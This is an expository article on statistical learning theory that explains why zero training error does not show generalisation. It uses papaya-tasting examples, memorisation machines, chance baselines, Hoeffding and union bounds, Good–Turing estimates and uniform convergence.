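# Memorisation Machines: Why Zero Training Error Does Not Show That a Classifier Has Learned

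## Training error, population error and chance

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or a species to a photograph. A learning rule is a procedure that produces a classifier from training examples, which are inputs with their labels. A memorisation machine is a classifier that stores its training examples and returns the stored label when one of those inputs comes up again. For any other input, it returns a label that is unrelated to the input. It therefore makes no mistakes on the training examples and does no better than chance on new ones.

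The phrase "memorisation machine" appears in *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, which says that "High accuracy on the training set means nothing." If a rule that has learned nothing can get a perfect training score, that score needs further support before it counts as evidence about new inputs. The chapter discusses this problem for linear models, the simplest in use, where it is still necessary to explain why fitting a model to the examples should turn out any better than memorising them.

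### Papayas

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the problem with an example. A newcomer to a Pacific island, who has never eaten a papaya, wants to predict whether a papaya in the market will be tasty. The newcomer uses two features: colour, which runs from dark green through orange and red to dark brown, and softness, which runs from rock hard to mushy. The newcomer rates each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a papaya becomes a point in a square. That point is the input, x, and the label, y, is 1 for tasty and 0 for not tasty. The newcomer buys n papayas, records the colour and softness of each, and eats them, which gives n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ).

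To reason about uneaten papayas, the theory assumes that all papayas, eaten and uneaten, are drawn independently from one probability distribution D over pairs of input and label. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory* that D can have any shape. It must not change over time, however. Independence is a safe assumption for a large collection of digits handwritten by many different people. It fails badly in drug discovery, where testing a compound is expensive, so chemists pick by hand the few that they test. It would also fail if the newcomer bought every papaya from one stall. The problem is difficult because the learner does not know D and can only get information about it from the examples.

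D covers labels as well as inputs, so two papayas with the same colour and softness may have different labels. The newcomer may have mislabelled one, perhaps because he had a cold that day, or colour and softness may not be enough to determine taste.

On the simple island that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe, papayas are spread evenly over the square. The tasty ones are exactly those in a smaller central square with half the area, which runs from about 0.15 to 0.85 on each scale, so half of all papayas are tasty. The newcomer doesn't know how the papayas are spread or which region contains the tasty ones.

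### Two errors and the gap between them

A classifier is a function h that takes any input and returns a label. Suppose an islander tells the newcomer, before the first tasting, that the medium-soft ones are good and colour doesn't matter. This advice defines a classifier, which we call the softness rule, with h(x) = 1 if softness lies between 0.15 and 0.85, and h(x) = 0 otherwise.

Its population error is the probability that it is wrong on a new draw (X, Y) from D:

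population error of h = P[h(X) ≠ Y]

On the simple island, the softness rule labels about 70% of papayas as tasty, but only 50% are. It labels every tasty papaya correctly, so its only mistakes are the medium-soft papayas that are too green or too brown. Its population error, the proportion of all papayas it mislabels, is therefore about 0.21. Population error is also called true risk, true error and, confusingly, generalisation error.

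The newcomer cannot do that sum without knowing D. What the newcomer can do is count mistakes on the papayas already eaten. The training error is the fraction of the training examples that h gets wrong:

training error of h = (number of examples i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ) / n

Many authors call it empirical error or empirical risk. If the softness rule is wrong on one papaya out of ten, its training error is 0.10. The generalisation gap is the difference,

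generalisation gap = population error − training error

and here it is 0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11. Ten papayas made the rule look about twice as good as it is.

Rearranging the definition gives population error = training error + gap, so good prediction needs both a small training error and a small gap. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a classifier "generalizes well" when its two errors are close together, even if both are large. A classifier that calls every papaya tasty generalises well in this sense, although it is wrong about half the time both on the sample and in the market. The memorisation machine has a small training error but not a small gap.

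A learning rule A takes the training examples S and returns a classifier A(S). Usually it may choose only from a set of classifiers fixed before the data arrive, called the model class (or hypothesis class). For papayas, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest the class of rectangles. Each classifier draws a rectangle in the colour–softness square, with sides parallel to the axes, and predicts "tasty" inside and "not tasty" outside. This class includes the softness rule, which is a rectangle that spans every colour, and the true central square. The most natural learning rule, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks whichever classifier in the class has the lowest training error. The memorisation machine shows the weakness of ERM, because its training error is zero and no classifier can have a lower one.

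### The best possible classifier

How low can population error go? Write η(x) for the probability that an input x has label 1:

η(x) = P[Y = 1 given X = x]

At any given x, answering 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and answering 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The best anyone can do is to give the likelier answer, and to do so at every x separately. The result is the Bayes classifier:

h*(x) = 1 if η(x) ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise

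MIT's *Classification Fundamentals*, a set of graduate lecture notes, proves that no classifier has a lower population error than h*. The proof compares h* with another classifier one input at a time. Where the two agree, they have the same probability of error. Where they differ, the other classifier's probability of error is higher by |2η(x) − 1|. These differences are never negative, so their average over inputs cannot be negative either. The population error of h*, called the Bayes error, is the average over inputs of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x).

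On the simple island, η is 1 inside the central square and 0 outside, so the Bayes classifier is the central square and the Bayes error is zero. Now suppose that one papaya in ten, at random, tastes the opposite of what its position predicts. The Bayes classifier is still the central square, but it now errs 10% of the time, and even perfect knowledge of the island would not reduce that error. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the more realistic example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, any guess at that height is wrong at least 40% of the time.

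The Bayes classifier is a benchmark rather than a practical method, because computing it requires knowing D. No classifier's population error can be lower than the Bayes error. On the island where one papaya in ten goes against its type, the Bayes error is 0.10, so any classifier with zero training error has a generalisation gap of at least 0.10.

### What counts as chance

At the other end of the scale is the error of someone who ignores the input. With two equally common labels, this is one half, the same as for a coin flip, but with unequal labels it can be much lower. Suppose the island has a poor year and only one papaya in ten is tasty. Someone who says "not tasty" every time is then wrong 10% of the time. Their 90% accuracy would look respectable in a report, even though they have learned nothing about colour or softness.

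Chance, properly, is the error of the best prediction that ignores the input. That prediction is always the commonest label, so

chance = 1 − (share of the commonest label)

Randomising does not help. With two labels, someone who gives the rarer label a fraction q of the time has an error somewhere on the straight line between the error of always giving the common label (q = 0) and that of always giving the rare one (q = 1), and the lowest point of the line is at q = 0. Other definitions of chance are in circulation, and they give higher errors that are easier to beat:

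| Shares of the labels | Always the commonest label | Guessing in proportion to the shares | Guessing every label equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75 / 25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| ten labels, 10 each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The figures in the table are error rates. The first column is easy to check with scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Its documentation includes a dummy classifier that always predicts the most frequent label, and on a toy dataset split three to one it has an accuracy of 0.75, which is an error rate of 0.25. *Neuronal Decoding of Decisions in Multidimensional Feature Space*, a paper on reading decisions from brain activity, points out that this classifier and one that guesses each label in proportion to its frequency give different chance levels, so the claimed improvement over chance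 depends on which one is used. The paper recommends reporting balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on each label, so that the mix of labels no longer matters.

The choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to have learned anything useful. In *Linking neurological status to functional outcomes in spinal cord injury*, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict how well patients would later function. Every model beat random chance, which the paper puts at an accuracy of 0.20 to 0.24 for tasks with four or five possible outcomes. But on two of the tasks with early data, indoor mobility and bladder function, three of the models did worse than always predicting the most common outcome.

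High accuracy can also hide what a classifier gets wrong. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives the example of a detector with 900 negative cases and 100 positive ones. If it labels every case negative, it is 90% accurate but finds none of the positive cases it was built to find.

High accuracy on held-out data can still mostly reflect the base rate, meaning the share of the most common label. Klingwort, Leach and Burger (2026), in *Performance of models for monitoring sustainable development goals from remote sensing*, pooled 86 held-out accuracy figures from 20 studies that classify land and buildings in images from satellites and similar sources. The average was about 0.90. They tested whether fourteen features, including the type of model, the resolution of the images and the number of classes, explained why some studies reported higher accuracy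 than others. Of these, only the share of the most common label mattered, and it explained 61% of the variation between studies. Twenty studies is a small sample, and one study supplied 27 of the 86 figures, but the share of the most common label stayed in the best-fitting models when they left that study out.

A classifier that does no better than chance is not necessarily a bad one. Suppose that a papaya's probability of being tasty ranges from 5% to 40% depending on its colour. Colour is then useful to a shopper, but the Bayes classifier predicts "not tasty" for every papaya because that is always the likelier answer. Knowing the colour therefore doesn't reduce the error rate, since information can do that only by changing a prediction.

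### One classifier, fixed in advance

The newcomer got the softness rule from an islander before tasting anything. Each papaya is an independent trial that the rule gets wrong with the same unknown probability, so working out how far its error on a sample can differ from its population error is the same problem as estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses. Wassily Hoeffding published the standard answer in 1963.

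MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for a sum of independent quantities that each stay between known limits. Here each quantity is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, and the bound simplifies. For a classifier h fixed before anyone sees the n examples, and any margin t > 0,

P[population error of h − error of h on the n examples ≥ t] ≤ exp(−2nt²)

The probability is over the draw of the sample. The same bound holds for the opposite error, where the sample makes the classifier look worse than it is. The right-hand side depends only on the number of examples and the margin, not on D or the complexity of h.

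Suppose the newcomer wants 95% confidence that the sample error does not understate the softness rule's population error by 0.01 or more. The right-hand side must then be at most 0.05. Solving exp(−2n × 0.01²) = 0.05 gives n = ln(20) / 0.0002, or about 14,980, which matches the rough figure of 15,000 fresh examples in Dive into Deep Learning. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) double the bound in their lecture notes to cover errors in both directions, which raises the requirement to about 18,400. With 100 papayas, their version gives a margin of about 0.14 either way at 95% confidence, which is too wide to distinguish a rule with an error of 0.21 from one with an error of 0.30.

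A rougher calculation gives a smaller number of examples. The error rate on n examples has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n) and closely follows a bell curve when n is large, so two standard deviations fit within ±0.01 once n reaches 10,000. Dive into Deep Learning notes that many popular benchmarks have test sets of about this size, yet researchers treat improvements of 0.01 or less as important. This is more reasonable when errors are rare. At a population error of 0.02, the standard deviation on 10,000 examples is about 0.0014, so a difference of 0.01 is large. Whatever the error rate, the margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

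This reasoning requires the islander to have stated the rule before the newcomer ate the papayas. A newcomer who eats 15,000 papayas and then adopts whichever rule fits them best cannot apply the inequality to that rule's training error, because they used the same papayas to choose the rule and to measure its error.

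## How a memorisation machine works

A memorisation machine consists of a table and a default label. Training fills the table with the examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). To classify an input x, the machine searches the table for an exact match. If there is one, it returns the label stored there, and if not, it returns the default:

h(x) = yᵢ if x = xᵢ for some i, and the default label otherwise

The machine has an entry for every training input, so its training error is zero unless the same input occurs with different labels. For example, two papayas might have the same colour and softness, but only one is tasty. No classifier can label both correctly. In such cases, the machine returns the most common label stored for that input, which keeps the training error as low as any classifier could make it.

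For inputs that are not in the table, the error depends entirely on the default. In the poor year, when one papaya in ten is tasty, a machine that defaults to "not tasty" misclassifies 10% of the papayas it has not stored, which is chance level, while one that defaults to "tasty" misclassifies 90%.

Several textbooks describe a version of this machine. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David begin with a spam filter that stores every email the user has marked as spam. It discards a new email if it matches a stored one and delivers everything else. They grant that this is sometimes useful, but the filter cannot recognise a spam email it has not stored. A textbook chapter titled *Machine Learning* describes the same method for any problem with two labels. The machine lists only the positive training examples and labels everything else negative. This gives zero training error because the negative training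 examples are not on the list and are therefore labelled correctly.

Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, describes a "notebook classifier", which has room to store the labels of a fixed number of training examples and gives every later input the same label. If the labels are balanced, it mislabels about half of these later inputs. Burges also compares a model that can fit any training set to a botanist with a photographic memory who refuses to call a new plant a tree if its leaf count differs from that of every tree she remembers.

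### An example on the unit interval

von Luxburg and Schölkopf work through a case simple enough to calculate exactly. Inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The label is −1 if x is below 0.5 and +1 otherwise, with no noise. The machine stores its training examples and uses +1 as the default.

Suppose the training inputs are 0.12, 0.31, 0.47, 0.68 and 0.90, with labels −1, −1, −1, +1 and +1. The machine returns all five labels correctly. Its table has no entry for 0.1201, so it answers +1, although the stored input 0.12 is only 0.0001 away and has the label −1. It answers −1 at exactly three points of the interval and +1 everywhere else.

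Three points have no length, so a new input has probability zero of landing on one of them. In practice every new input therefore gets the default, which is wrong whenever the input is below 0.5:

population error = P[X < 0.5] = 1/2

More data does not help, because any finite set of points has zero length. At every sample size, the training error is 0, and the population error and generalisation gap are both 1/2. Changing the default to −1 would only move the mistakes to the other half of the interval.

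A classifier that answers −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards is never wrong, so the Bayes error is zero. A learner that considered only cut-off points could get close to this classifier from the same five examples. Any cut-off between 0.47 and 0.68 fits all five, and the midpoint, 0.575, has a population error of 0.075. With n examples, a cut-off halfway between the nearest inputs on either side of the boundary has an expected population error of about 1/(2n), or 0.5% at n = 100. The memorisation machine also has zero training error, but its population error does not fall as n grows.

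Statisticians call a learning rule consistent if its population error approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows. Here the best achievable error is 0, but the machine's error stays at 1/2, so the machine is not consistent.

### The same machine as a polynomial

It would be easy to blame the table. A rule that stores a list and searches it looks like a trick, and one might hope to exclude it by insisting that a classifier be a proper mathematical formula. But the machine can be written as a formula too. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set this as an exercise, to show that a polynomial can reproduce the lookup rule with default 0, and Gonen (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning Solution Manual*, gives the polynomial:

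p(x) = −∏ ‖x − xᵢ‖², with the product taken over the training examples labelled 1

Here ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between x and xᵢ. The classifier predicts 1 where p(x) ≥ 0 and 0 elsewhere.

At a training example labelled 1, one of the factors is a squared distance of zero, so p(x) = 0 and the prediction is 1. At any other x, every factor is greater than zero, so the product is positive, the minus sign makes p(x) negative, and the prediction is 0. The classifier therefore also gets the training examples labelled 0 right, even though they don't appear in the formula, provided that none of them coincides with an example labelled 1.

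Take two tasty papayas, one with colour 0.4 and softness 0.5, the other with colour 0.6 and softness 0.3. Writing c for colour and s for softness,

p(c, s) = −[(c − 0.4)² + (s − 0.5)²] × [(c − 0.6)² + (s − 0.3)²]

At the first papaya, p is 0, so the prediction is "tasty". At colour 0.41 and softness 0.5, the factors are 0.0001 and 0.0761, so p is about −0.0000076 and the prediction is "not tasty". The polynomial is smooth and never positive, and it reaches zero only at the two stored papayas. The classifier memorises them by predicting "tasty" only where p is zero.

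If the sample contains k tasty papayas, the polynomial has degree 2k, so its complexity grows with the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that a learner which minimises training error over polynomials of every degree may overfit, meaning it fits the training examples closely but new ones badly. The form of the classifier does not show whether this has happened.

A small change to the cut-off stops the formula from being a memorisation machine. If the classifier predicts 1 wherever p(x) is above some tiny negative number, it predicts "tasty" in a small region around each stored papaya. On the simple island, most papayas close to a tasty one are tasty too, so the population error drops slightly below 1/2. The training error is still zero if the region is small enough. Nearest-neighbour rules extend this idea by giving every new input the label of the closest stored example. They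 also store all their examples, so storage alone does not make a classifier a memorisation machine. Its answers to new inputs must also be unrelated to those inputs.

### When inputs repeat

On the unit interval no input ever comes up twice. Real measurements have limited precision, and emails, words and medical codes do repeat, so a table is sometimes useful. If every input has a fixed label, the machine makes no mistakes on inputs it has stored, and

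population error = (probability that a new input is unseen) × (error of the default on unseen inputs)

Suppose the newcomer rates colour and softness in 1,000 equal steps each. This gives a million possible ratings, all equally likely on the simple island, and half of them are tasty (a few thousand straddle the boundary of the tasty region, which makes almost no difference). The probability that none of n papayas has a particular rating is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−n/1,000,000). This is also the expected share of ratings that are still unseen, and the default is wrong on half of those.

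| Papayas tasted | Unseen probability | Expected population error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 45.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 36.8% | 18.4% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.0% | 2.5% |

A million papayas are not enough to fill a table with a million entries, because many of them repeat ratings that are already there. After three million, a fresh test set would show about 97.5% accuracy, which would correctly estimate how often the machine will be right. This would not show that the machine had learned what makes a papaya tasty, because it is still wrong half the time on ratings that are not in the table, just as it was after the first papaya. The figures would be essentially the same if a single coin flip had permanently set each rating's label. To tell memory from generalisation, the newcomer would have to score the unseen ratings separately.

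Coarser measurement fills the table faster. With ten steps per feature there are only 100 ratings, and after 500 papayas less than 1% of them remain unseen. But 28 of the 100 ratings now straddle the edge of the tasty region, so even the best choice of label for each rating is wrong about 12% of the time. Rounding this coarsely also generalises to some extent, because it treats similar papayas as identical.

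Few real inputs are equally likely. Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, study the unseen probability, which they call the missing mass, for any distribution over a countable set. An input with probability p is absent from n draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and if it is absent it adds p to the unseen probability. The expected total is therefore

expected unseen probability = Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, summed over all inputs

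"Memorisation Machines" proves that, with N possible inputs and n training draws, the chance that a new draw is an input missing from the training sample is never more than N/(en), where e is about 2.718. For a million inputs and ten million draws, the limit is 3.7%. Equally likely inputs would give a chance of only about 0.005%, but some distributions come very close to the limit. In the worst case, one input has a probability of about 90%, and the other 999,999 have a probability of about one in ten million each. Ten million draws miss each rare input with a probability of about 37%, and the rare inputs together make up about 10% of draws, so the chance is about 3.7%. When there are no more draws than possible inputs, equally likely inputs are the worst case.

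### Estimating the unseen probability

The newcomer does not know the distribution, so cannot calculate that sum. But the newcomer can estimate it from the sample alone, using the fraction of draws whose input occurs exactly once. This is called the Good–Turing estimate, after Alan Turing, who developed it while working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953.

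Suppose ten papayas have six different ratings between them. Two ratings have three papayas each, and the other four have one each. Four of the ten papayas therefore have a rating that no other papaya in the sample shares, so the estimated probability that a new papaya has an unseen rating is 4/10.

This works because each papaya in the sample can be treated as new and compared with the other nine. Its rating is missing from those nine exactly when it occurs once in the ten, so the fraction of such papayas is how often a table built from nine papayas would lack the tenth's rating. On average, the estimate equals the expected unseen probability after n − 1 draws instead of n, which makes it slightly too high, by at most 1/n. On the grid with a million ratings, a sample of three million papayas should include about 149,000 whose rating occurs once, which gives the right answer of 5.0%.

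The unseen probability also stays close to its average. Berend and Kontorovich quote a bound by McAllester and Ortiz that limits the chance of a deviation of ε or more to at most 2exp(−nε²). For 100,000 draws and ε = 0.01, that is less than one in 10,000, whatever the distribution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same estimate to analyse a language model's errors on arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from any pattern. For such facts, the fraction of training examples that occur only once indicates how much is missing from the training data.

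The estimate needs no labels, because it concerns only whether an input is in the table. With fixed labels, the newcomer can also count the papayas whose rating occurs once and whose label differs from the default. Their share of the sample estimates the machine's population error. So the training data contain evidence that the machine will fail on new papayas, even though its training error is zero.

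### Memorize, a rule that works in the limit

A domain is countable if one could list its inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. The whole numbers are countable, and so are all possible emails, since each is a finite string of characters, but the points between 0 and 1 are not. In chapter 7 of their textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the lookup rule Memorize and state that it is consistent on every countable domain, meaning that its population error approaches the Bayes error as the sample grows, whatever the distribution and the labels.

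Gonen proves this for fixed labels, where the Bayes error is zero. Choose a target error ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ, and list the inputs from the most to the least likely. Their probabilities add up to 1, so at some point in the list the inputs still to come have a total probability below ε. Call the number of inputs up to that point N, and the probability of the rarest of them η. A sample of n draws misses any particular one of these N inputs with probability at most (1 − η)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ηn). The probability of missing at least one of them is therefore at most N·e^(−ηn), and this is no more than δ once

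n ≥ ln(N/δ) / η

From then on, with probability at least 1 − δ, the table contains all N common inputs. The machine can be wrong only on the other inputs, which together have probability below ε.

On the unit interval, the argument fails at the first step because each point has probability zero, so any finite set of points does too.

The required sample size depends on the distribution. Suppose the first input has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. For an error below 1% with 95% confidence, N is 7, η is 1/128, and 633 examples are enough. For a million equally likely inputs, N is about 990,000 and the formula gives 16.8 million examples. This is more than the machine needs, because the proof requires every common input to be in the table. The expected unseen probability is already down to 1% after 4.6 million draws. Researchers are still improving such bounds, and *Estimation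 of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) derives a new one for the unseen probability. Gonen's formula uses N and η, which depend on the unknown distribution, so a learner cannot use it to decide when to stop collecting data.

With noisy labels, the machine needs more data, but its error still approaches the Bayes error. If one papaya in ten tastes the opposite of what its rating predicts, a single stored papaya is weak evidence. With three stored copies of a rating, the majority label is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the machine's error on that rating is about 12%, compared with a Bayes error of 10%. As copies accumulate, the majority label is almost always right. However, the training error is no longer zero, because copies of the same rating have conflicting labels.

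Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that this is learning, because Memorize does not generalise, by which they mean using the examples it has seen to predict the label of one it has not. They point out that it is the same "bad learner" they had used to illustrate overfitting. Its success leads them to doubt consistency as a standard, and they show how easily a learning rule can meet it. One can run a rule that comes with a bound on its own population error, then discard the result and use Memorize if the bound is not good enough. On a countable domain, the combined rule is consistent for every possible labelling, even though the original rule is no better at predicting new inputs than before.

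Their doubt seems right for the spam filter. Spammers can vary each message, so a filter that recognises only exact repeats may need far more emails than anyone will ever receive. The doubt seems less compelling when the domain is small. It is sensible to build a table of all 100 coarse papaya ratings, and a shopper who has one has little need for a general rule.

### No guaranteed rate

Consistency means that once the distribution and labels are fixed, some sample size is large enough. That size can depend on the distribution and labels, so no single size has to be large enough for every case. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this order of choices to explain why Memorize does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that no learning rule can learn every labelling of an infinite domain from a sample whose size is fixed in advance. In the theorem, the sample size is fixed first,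 and the distribution and labels are then chosen to make the rule fail.

Against Memorize, the opponent uses very rare inputs. A sample of n draws will almost certainly miss any particular input whose probability is below 1/n². If enough such inputs together make up, say, a tenth of the distribution, then about a tenth of it remains unseen. The opponent can add still rarer inputs for larger samples. Berend and Kontorovich prove that this can make the unseen share shrink as slowly as one likes. For any sequence of numbers below 1 that decreases towards zero, some distribution on the whole numbers has an expected unseen probability above that sequence at every sample size. With the sequence 1/(2 + log₁₀ n), for instance, more than 12% of the distribution remains unseen on average after a million examples, and more than 7% after a trillion. If the unseen inputs all have the label that is not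 the default, those figures are also the machine's error.

A better learning rule does not avoid this if it has to allow for every possible labelling. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, explain that under mild conditions there is a learning rule whose expected error tends to zero for every distribution with noise-free labels, even when the inputs are points on a line. But for any such rule and any rate of improvement, there is a distribution on which the rule falls behind that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. They credit this result to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi.

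A learner can do better when most labellings can be ruled out beforehand. If the right answer is known to be a single cut-off on a line, as in the unit interval example, Bousquet and colleagues note that a learning rule can guarantee an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the right answer is known to be one of a finite list of classifiers, the error shrinks exponentially, at a rate that depends on the distribution.

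## Why choosing a classifier from the data spoils its training error

On the unit interval, the memorisation machine has zero training error at every sample size, while its population error stays at 1/2. This seems to contradict the law of large numbers, under which the average of many independent measurements approaches their expected value. Training error is an average over n examples, so it should approach population error as n grows.

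If a classifier h is fixed in advance, its training error on enough independent examples is close to its population error with high probability, by Hoeffding's inequality. Let Zᵢ be 1 if h is wrong on example i and 0 otherwise, so that training error is the average of the Zᵢ. Because h does not depend on the examples, the expected value of each Zᵢ is the population error of h.

Now suppose a learning rule uses the sample S to choose a classifier A(S). Zᵢ is then 1 if A(S) is wrong on example i, but example i helped to determine A(S). The expected value of Zᵢ therefore need not equal the population error, which is the probability that A(S) is wrong on a new example that had no influence on it. For the memorisation machine, every Zᵢ is 0. Their average still approaches their expected value, as the law of large numbers requires, but that value is 0, while the population error is 1/2.

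For any one classifier, a sample rarely gives a badly misleading estimate of its error. But the samples that mislead differ from one classifier to another, and a learning rule chooses its classifier after the sample is drawn, so it can easily choose one whose error that sample understates.

With ERM, the bias always runs in the same direction. Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM returns and h° the one with the lowest population error in the class. On every sample, the training error of ĥ is at most that of h°. Since h° does not depend on the sample, its expected training error equals its population error, and no classifier in the class has a lower one. Therefore

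expected training error of ĥ ≤ population error of h° ≤ expected population error of ĥ

On average, then, ERM's training error is never too high, and it is usually too low.

### A million guessers

Suppose 2²⁰ people, a little over a million, offer to predict which papayas are tasty. Each flips a fair coin for every papaya without looking at the fruit. The newcomer tastes 20 papayas and hires whoever made the fewest mistakes.

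A given guesser gets all 20 right with probability 1/2²⁰. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − 1/2²⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

So there is a 63% chance that the newcomer hires someone with a training error of zero. That person will flip a fair coin for the next papaya too, so their population error is still 1/2. On average 21 guessers make at most one mistake, and the chance that nobody does is less than one in a billion, so the newcomer will almost certainly be impressed even if no guesser is perfect.

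If the newcomer had picked one guesser before the tasting, the chance of that person getting all 20 answers right by luck would have been about one in a million, so a perfect score would have been a good reason to suspect that the guesser knew something about papayas. The same 20 answers are weaker evidence when the newcomer picks the guesser after the tasting, because the newcomer might have hired any of the many other people if they had scored perfectly instead.

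The memorisation machine reaches zero training error without any luck. Suppose the newcomer is unsure whether taste follows a rule or whether a separate coin flip fixed the label of each possible rating. The machine's training error is certain to be zero in either case. Evidence can shift the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other, so this training error leaves the newcomer as unsure as before.

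An islander stated the softness rule in advance, so a perfect score from it would be evidence. On the simple island, the rule gets 20 papayas out of 20 right about 1% of the time. With coin-flip labels it would do so about once in a million times, so a perfect score would favour the simple island by roughly 10,000 to 1. A perfect fit from a larger class can also be evidence. If the newcomer fixes M classifiers beforehand, the chance that at least one of them fits n coin-flip labels perfectly is at most M/2ⁿ, which is below 0.1% for 1,000 classifiers and 20 papayas.

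### The cost of choosing among M classifiers

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. Zhao (2026) uses this bound in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, to extend Hoeffding's inequality from one classifier to a finite class.

Take M classifiers, all fixed before the sample arrives. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality in both directions gives

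P[its training and population errors differ by t or more] ≤ 2exp(−2nt²)

Adding up M of these terms gives

P[they differ by t or more for at least one of the M] ≤ 2M·exp(−2nt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the acceptable probability of failure, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

gap ≤ √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

The bound covers all M classifiers at once, so it covers whichever one the learning rule picks. With δ = 0.05, it gives these limits on the gap:

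| Examples | 1 classifier | 1,000 classifiers | 2²⁰ classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.030 |

With 20 papayas and 2²⁰ guessers, the limit of 0.66 is too loose to be useful, since a guesser with zero training error could still have a population error as high as 0.66, and coin flips achieve 0.50. With 10,000 papayas, the limit is 0.03. The best guesser would then have a training error of about 0.476, which is 0.024 below its population error of 0.50, so the limit is not far from the actual gap.

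The number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of the class, because M enters only through its logarithm. For a margin of 0.01, one classifier needs 18,400 examples and a million classifiers need about 87,800, less than five times as many. However, M has to include every classifier that the rule might have returned on some other sample, even if the newcomer never looked at most of them. The bound can also be too pessimistic. If two classifiers give nearly the same answers, a sample that is misleading about one is also misleading about the other, but the sum counts that sample twice.

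Zhao derives a sharper limit for classifiers with zero training error. A classifier whose population error exceeds ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Adding this up over the class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the whole sample has

population error ≤ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / n

For 2²⁰ classifiers and 10,000 examples, this limit is 0.0017. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n because the only classifiers to rule out are bad ones that make no mistakes on the training examples.

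Zhao reads such bounds as a form of Occam's principle. A classifier with a description much shorter than n bits is unlikely to fit n arbitrary labels. Singling out one of the 2²⁰ guessers takes 20 bits, and the newcomer had only 20 labels to test them on. A memorisation machine needs at least one bit for each label it stores, so its description grows as fast as the data.

### Uniform convergence

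A model class has uniform convergence if, with enough data, the training errors of all its classifiers are likely to be accurate at once. This means that for any margin ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size that is large enough for every distribution D. With at least that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every classifier in the class has a training error within ε of its population error. Every finite class has this property, by the union bound.

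Uniform convergence makes ERM safe. Let G be the largest difference between training and population error, in either direction, for any classifier in the class on the sample at hand. Then

population error of ĥ ≤ training error of ĥ + G
≤ training error of h° + G
≤ population error of h° + 2G

The first and last lines use the definition of G, and the middle line holds because ERM picks the classifier with the lowest training error. So the population error of ERM's choice exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most 2G. With 2²⁰ classifiers and 10,000 papayas, 2G is at most 0.06 with 95% confidence. If the best classifier is the softness rule, which has a population error of 0.21, ERM's choice will have an error of at most 0.27. This bound depends on how good the best classifier in the class is, and for the class of guessers it is 0.56.

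The class of all lookup tables has no such guarantee. It contains every finite table of inputs and labels, with either label as the default. Suppose the inputs come from the unit interval and every label is +1. For any sample of n examples, the class contains a table that stores exactly those examples and defaults to −1. Its training error is 0, but its population error is 1 because a new input has probability zero of matching a stored one. So G is 1 for every sample of every size. The class also contains a table with the same entries that defaults to +1, which is never wrong. Both tables have zero training error, so ERM does not favour either one.

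The law of large numbers still holds for each table separately. If the newcomer had written down the bad table before the sample arrived, that table would almost certainly have been wrong on every example. But every sample, however large, has its own bad table.

On the grid of a million possible ratings, the class of tables is finite. Each table assigns one of two labels to each rating, so there are 2^1,000,000 tables. The union bound then guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 after about 35 million papayas. If the ratings are equally likely, a sample of that size almost certainly contains every one of them, which leaves the newcomer no unseen ratings to predict.

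A class of infinitely many classifiers can still have uniform convergence. Rectangles are one example, as can be shown with the VC dimension, a subtler measure than a count of the classifiers.

### Held-out data

A simpler remedy is to score the classifier on examples that had no part in choosing it. Suppose the newcomer has 2,000 papayas, trains on 1,000 and keeps the other 1,000 back. The trained classifier doesn't depend on the held-out papayas, so Hoeffding's inequality applies again, however complicated the classifier is, with a margin of 0.043 at 95% confidence. If the measurements are exact, so that no rating repeats, a memorisation machine would have a held-out error close to 1/2, and the newcomer would see immediately that it had not learned.

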